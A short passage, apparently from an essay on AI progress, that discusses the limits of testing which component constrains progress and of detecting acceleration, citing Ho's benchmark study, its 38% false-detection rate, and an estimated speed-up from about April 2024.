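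Even a successful prediction would show only that the component was scarce in the system researchers tested. A failed one might mean that the component was not scarce, or that the researchers supplied the wrong kind of data or updated the parameters badly.

It is also hard to tell whether progress has sped up after such a change. When Ho's benchmark study simulated histories in which progress never accelerated, its detection method still reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average. In the real data, it found that progress nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024. Reasoning models, which seem the obvious explanation, appeared several months later, so anyone who credits them with the acceleration has to argue that the estimated date is wrong or that something else started it.
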